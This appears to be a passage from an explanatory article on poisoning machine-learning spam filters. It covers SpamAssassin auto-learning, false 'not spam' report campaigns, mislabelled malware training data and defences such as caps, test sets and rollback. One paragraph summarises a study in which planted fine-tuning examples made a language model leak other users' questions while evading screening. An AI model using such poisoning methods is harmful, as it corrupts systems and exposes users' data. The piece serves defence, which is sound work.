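The ham label may be even easier to get. A message that triggers no rules scores 0, which is below 0.1, so the filter learns it as ham. The wiki page warns that spam can get into the ham training data this way. Pseudospam with text from a newspaper could well be learned as ham without any help from careless users, provided that the spammer's headers and mail server don't trigger any rules either.

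The wiki page's author prefers a threshold slightly below 0, so that the filter learns a message as ham only if some rule counts in its favour. The author adds that this effectively turns off the learned component on systems with no such rules.

The documentation also describes an option to learn a message only when the learned component classified it differently from the label that automatic learning would give it. SpamAssassin leaves this off by default, so a hundred copies of an attack message all count even if the learned component already classified most of them the same way. The documentation says that the option usually works very well and slows the database's growth, but does not firmly claim that it improves accuracy.

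A new installation is especially easy to poison. According to Danami, the learned component by default takes effect only after it has at least 200 ham and 200 spam messages. At that point, four attack messages would make up 1 per cent of the training set.

### Labels from another system

Automatic labels can also come from a separate system. Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine was vulnerable because its labels depended partly on message bodies, which the network did not receive as input.

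*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) described a similar weakness in malware detection. Developers often train detectors on files labelled by commercial antivirus engines, or by VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many engines. The engines rely heavily on short patterns of bytes, while a learned detector usually summarises much more of the file. A small change can therefore reverse the label while barely changing the detector's summary of the file. Yang and colleagues used such changes to get malware labelled harmless and harmless programs labelled malicious.

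Researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets, obtained false labels from 13 antivirus engines for altered versions of these files, and trained eight detectors on data that included the altered versions. The detectors misclassified 92 per cent of the original files on average, although the poison for each target made up only 0.06 per cent of the training data. Poisoning one training set against all 60 targets at that rate would require 3.6 per cent of the data. The strongest of six defences reduced the attack's success rate only to 82 per cent, and performance on clean data hardly changed.

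Yang and colleagues also submitted altered harmless files to VirusTotal and got enough malicious verdicts to pass the thresholds developers commonly use. They did not show that a developer would collect those files and train on them. The error rates for malware detectors are also weak evidence about mail filters, but the weakness can arise with any kind of data whenever the labelling system and the learner use different parts of the same example.

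### Reports from users

Webmail providers train shared filters on reports from many users. An attacker can open accounts with the provider, send messages to them, and label those messages as spam or ham. Neither restriction in the Berkeley group's contamination assumption necessarily applies here. The attacker can supply ham labels, and might not need to imitate a rival's headers, because the accounts could subscribe to the rival's real newsletter and report it as spam.

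The share of training messages that are poisoned can make this attack look harder than it is. Suppose honest users report a spam campaign 5,000 times. In a filter like SpamBayes, trained on equal amounts of ham and spam, about 5,000 false "not spam" reports would bring the scores of tokens found only in that campaign back to 0.5. If the filter trains on 100 million messages, those false reports make up 0.005 per cent of the total.

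An attacker needs far fewer messages to poison one person's filter than to poison a shared one. If 10,000 people each have 1,000 training messages, ten attack messages would make up about 1 per cent of one person's training data, while the same share of a shared filter's data would take about 101,000. Poisoning all 10,000 personal filters would also take about 101,000 messages, but each owner's filter would have to accept the label the attacker wants. With a shared filter, the attacker can label the messages from their own accounts.

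Most people don't label enough mail to train a good personal filter. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) combines a shared filter with personal ones by adding each word's shared weight to the recipient's personal weight for it. If one user likes messages about Viagra, that user's personal weight for that word can cancel the shared weight without affecting anyone else.

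Storing a separate weight for every combination of word and user would take too much memory. The hashing trick instead uses a fixed formula to assign each word, and each such combination, to one of a limited number of slots. Unrelated items sometimes share a slot, which adds noise, but using more slots reduces it.

On 3.2 million emails from 400,000 users, the combined filter left about 30 per cent less spam in inboxes than a shared filter when both blocked 1 per cent of ham. To test it against malicious users, Attenberg and colleagues used 75,419 messages from the TREC 2007 collection and randomly labelled those sent to 20 or 40 per cent of the recipients. Both filters got worse, but with enough slots the combined one clearly did better.

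Attenberg and colleagues argue that random labels are a harder test than consistent lies, because a personal weight could learn to reverse a consistent liar's labels. This is plausible for an account that reports often, but not for thousands of accounts that each report once. In their training method, each report changes the shared weight and the reporter's personal weight by the same amount. The shared weight receives half the effect of the reports about a word if they all come from one account, but 99 per cent if they come equally from 99 accounts. The combined filter should therefore resist a few prolific liars much better than a large group of accounts.

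### Attempts on deployed filters

Most public evidence of poisoning in real mail systems concerns false "not spam" reports. In June 2010, Scarrow announced in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* that Microsoft was suing Boris Mizhen and others over spam sent to Hotmail. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. According to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010), Mizhen had settled an earlier Microsoft lawsuit by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop sending spam to Hotmail users.

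A year later, *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described "vote gaming" at a large, unnamed webmail provider. Spammers had taken over users' accounts and were using bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the spammers' servers keep sending for longer. Using four months of voting data, the researchers identified 1.1 million accounts that might have been compromised.

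Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't give the number of reports or say whether any attempt changed the filter.

These accounts are good evidence that spammers try to poison filters through reports, though the Hotmail account is an allegation by one side in a lawsuit. They are weaker evidence that the attempts succeed, because only Ramachandran and colleagues describe a benefit to the spammers, and their abstract includes no measurement of how much extra spam got through.

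False reports can also harm legitimate senders. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponisation and expects it wherever a company acts on user feedback. His examples come from outside mail. In one, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to lower the CNN app's ranking in two app stores. In another, a post on a black-market forum discussed how to use Google against a competitor.

There is little public evidence of dictionary or focused attacks on deployed filters. The strange messages in Nelson's dissertation could have been accidents, and none of the provider accounts above describes either attack. A dictionary attack big enough to ruin a large provider's filter would probably cause many complaints, so the lack of reports is some reason to think such attacks are rare. It is much weaker evidence that focused attacks are rare, because victims may never notice them.

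### Why screening is not enough

A provider could inspect contributed messages and discard suspicious ones, but attack messages need not look suspicious. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) gives an example from language models that companies adapt to a task by training them on conversations from the public. One model reproduced 2.4 per cent of other contributors' questions almost word for word without planted examples, and 8.8 per cent with 50 of them.

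The best screening method missed most of the planted examples. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.378. This attack was meant to extract data rather than cause misclassification, so the figure can't be applied to mail. But focused and pseudospam messages are hard to screen for the same reason, since each one can look like an ordinary contribution.

The safeguards below rely less on judging messages one at a time. The table shows which attacks they address.

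| Safeguard | Dictionary attack | Focused attack | False "not spam" reports | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits per sender and account | Raise the cost | Raise the cost slightly | Raise the cost | Argued |
| Weighting by account history | Helps only if reports supply the labels | Helps only if reports supply the labels | Helps most against new accounts | Argued |
| Protected test set | Detects it | Detects it if the set has similar mail | Detects it if the set has similar spam | Argued |
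| Comparison with the old filter | Detects it | May miss a single target | Detects large changes | Tested by Kaspersky on attacks against one company's mail |
| Delayed retraining | Gives time to find it | Makes the attacker plan ahead | Gives time to find the accounts | Argued |
| Rollback | Repairs the filter | Repairs the filter if someone notices | Repairs the filter | Follows from how filters store what they learn |
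| Signals other than content | Limit the damage | Can protect known senders | Help if they don't depend on reports | Argued |

### Limits on senders and accounts

Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses supply much of the training data. A provider can cap the number of examples from each user, or give a user's later reports less weight than earlier ones. For instance, if the nth report from an account counted for 1/n, a hundred reports would together have the weight of about five.

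Caps force the attacker to use more accounts. If the training set has 10 million honest reports, the attacker needs about 101,000 false ones to make up 1 per cent of the total. With a cap of five reports per account, that takes about 20,200 accounts. This would stop a small company with a grudge, but the spammers in the Hotmail and vote-gaming cases apparently had far more accounts. If 1.1 million accounts each sent one false report, they would supply almost 10 per cent of the training set.

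Attackers can also buy accounts. Bursztein blames the widespread use of such limits for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses. Microsoft's *Complaint* against Duong Dinh Tu and two other defendants alleges that they used bots to pass as human customers and open Outlook accounts. Limits per sender have the same weakness because, as Securelist points out, an attacker with a botnet can send from many addresses.

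According to Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?*, most internet providers look for multiple reports, so one mistaken report is little cause for worry. Waiting for several reports before acting also stops a single malicious account, but it slows the response to new spam.

Giving more weight to accounts with a long record of accurate reports should help against newly opened accounts, as in the Hotmail case. It should help less against vote gaming, because hijacked accounts may have been used honestly for years. Ramachandran and colleagues instead used clustering, which groups accounts by similarity, and reported a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent. If that is the share of honest accounts wrongly identified, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would misjudge 170,000 of them. Ignoring votes from those accounts would do little harm, but closing them would do much more.

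### Testing a new filter before release

Bursztein also suggests a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify accurately before release. The owner has to keep this set separate from incoming mail. Otherwise it could contain the same poison as the training data, as Kaspersky's test sample did.

Almost any clean test set would reveal a dictionary attack that misclassifies a third of ham. To detect a focused attack, the set must include rare but important mail, such as bids, first messages from customers and letters from lawyers, and the owner has to check each category separately. If 10 of 10,000 test messages are bids, blocking all of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Even ten bids are useful when checked separately, because an attack that blocks each bid with a probability of one half would let all ten through only about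 once in 1,000 tests.

The test set still can't include email from someone who has never written before. It also goes out of date as mail changes, and Securelist questions how long such a set stays useful.

Securelist's researchers prefer to compare the new filter with the last stable version. They first tried standard statistical tests on the two filters' predictions. With a large sample, the tests showed significant differences even between two filters trained on clean mail, but with a smaller one they often showed none, because the sample might not include the targeted company's mail.

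The researchers then compared both filters' scores for legitimate mail using the Wasserstein metric, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match another. They also compared filters trained on clean mail from different periods to learn how much change was normal. A new filter failed the test if its scores had moved significantly more than normal.

This test detected the two attacks meant to take effect at once, and raised no alarm for normal filters. It missed the delayed attack, in which the marker was a date a year ahead. Running both versions on live mail wouldn't reveal that attack either until the date arrived. Securelist recommends checking the training data for possible markers, but does not report testing this. It also gives no error rates for the Wasserstein test, so it is unclear how small an attack the test could detect. An attack that blocks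 one future letter would probably change too little to detect.

### Delay, rollback and other signals

An owner can wait a week or two before training on new mail. In that time, users may correct labels, and a provider may discover that some of the accounts were fake. The delay also thwarts a focused attack that begins just before a deadline, though a contractor who knows a tender's date months ahead can start earlier.

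Retraining less often differs from delaying and does little good by itself. If the filter retrains every four weeks instead of every week, attack messages still make up the same share of the mail that arrives between updates. The attacker has 13 chances a year instead of 52, but each successful attack lasts at least four weeks unless someone intervenes. The longer interval helps if the owner uses it to check the data and test the new filter properly.

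Retraining less often or delaying training leaves the filter more out of date. On average, the filter is half a week out of date with weekly retraining and two weeks with four-weekly retraining. A two-week delay before training adds another two weeks in either case. *Man vs. Machine* (2014), a study of how to detect malicious crowdsourcing workers, treats periodic retraining as necessary for learned systems. The Berkeley experiments can't show how much accuracy a mail filter would lose by waiting, because they used randomly sampled inboxes. The loss is probably small for a filter that mainly handles correspondence in a stable business, and larger for one that faces new spam campaigns every day.

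If an attack gets through, the owner can return to an earlier version of the filter, but the next retraining will poison it again if the attack messages stay in the archive. SpamAssassin's training tool, *sa-learn*, has a command to forget a message. For a filter that stores only counts, like SpamBayes, subtracting the attack messages restores the old token scores exactly. The owner has to know which messages to remove, so it helps to record each message's sender, label and date of training. Rollback doesn't deliver legitimate mail, such as a bid, that the filter has already blocked, so someone also has to run the repaired filter on the spam folder.

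A filter can also use evidence that the attacker's words don't affect. According to Bursztein, Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations. A rule that accepts verified mail from established correspondents would protect a regular supplier's mail from a focused attack, but not a new customer's. Reputation is less useful against false reports if the provider bases it on the same reports, as the vote-gaming case shows.

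Other signals protect the user only if the learned component cannot easily outweigh them. But SpamAssassin's wiki page recommends that users give the learned component more weight once it works reliably, up to 9 points for messages it rates most likely to be spam. Since 5 points are enough to mark a message as spam, a poisoned learned component could then block a message unless other rules subtracted more than 4 points.
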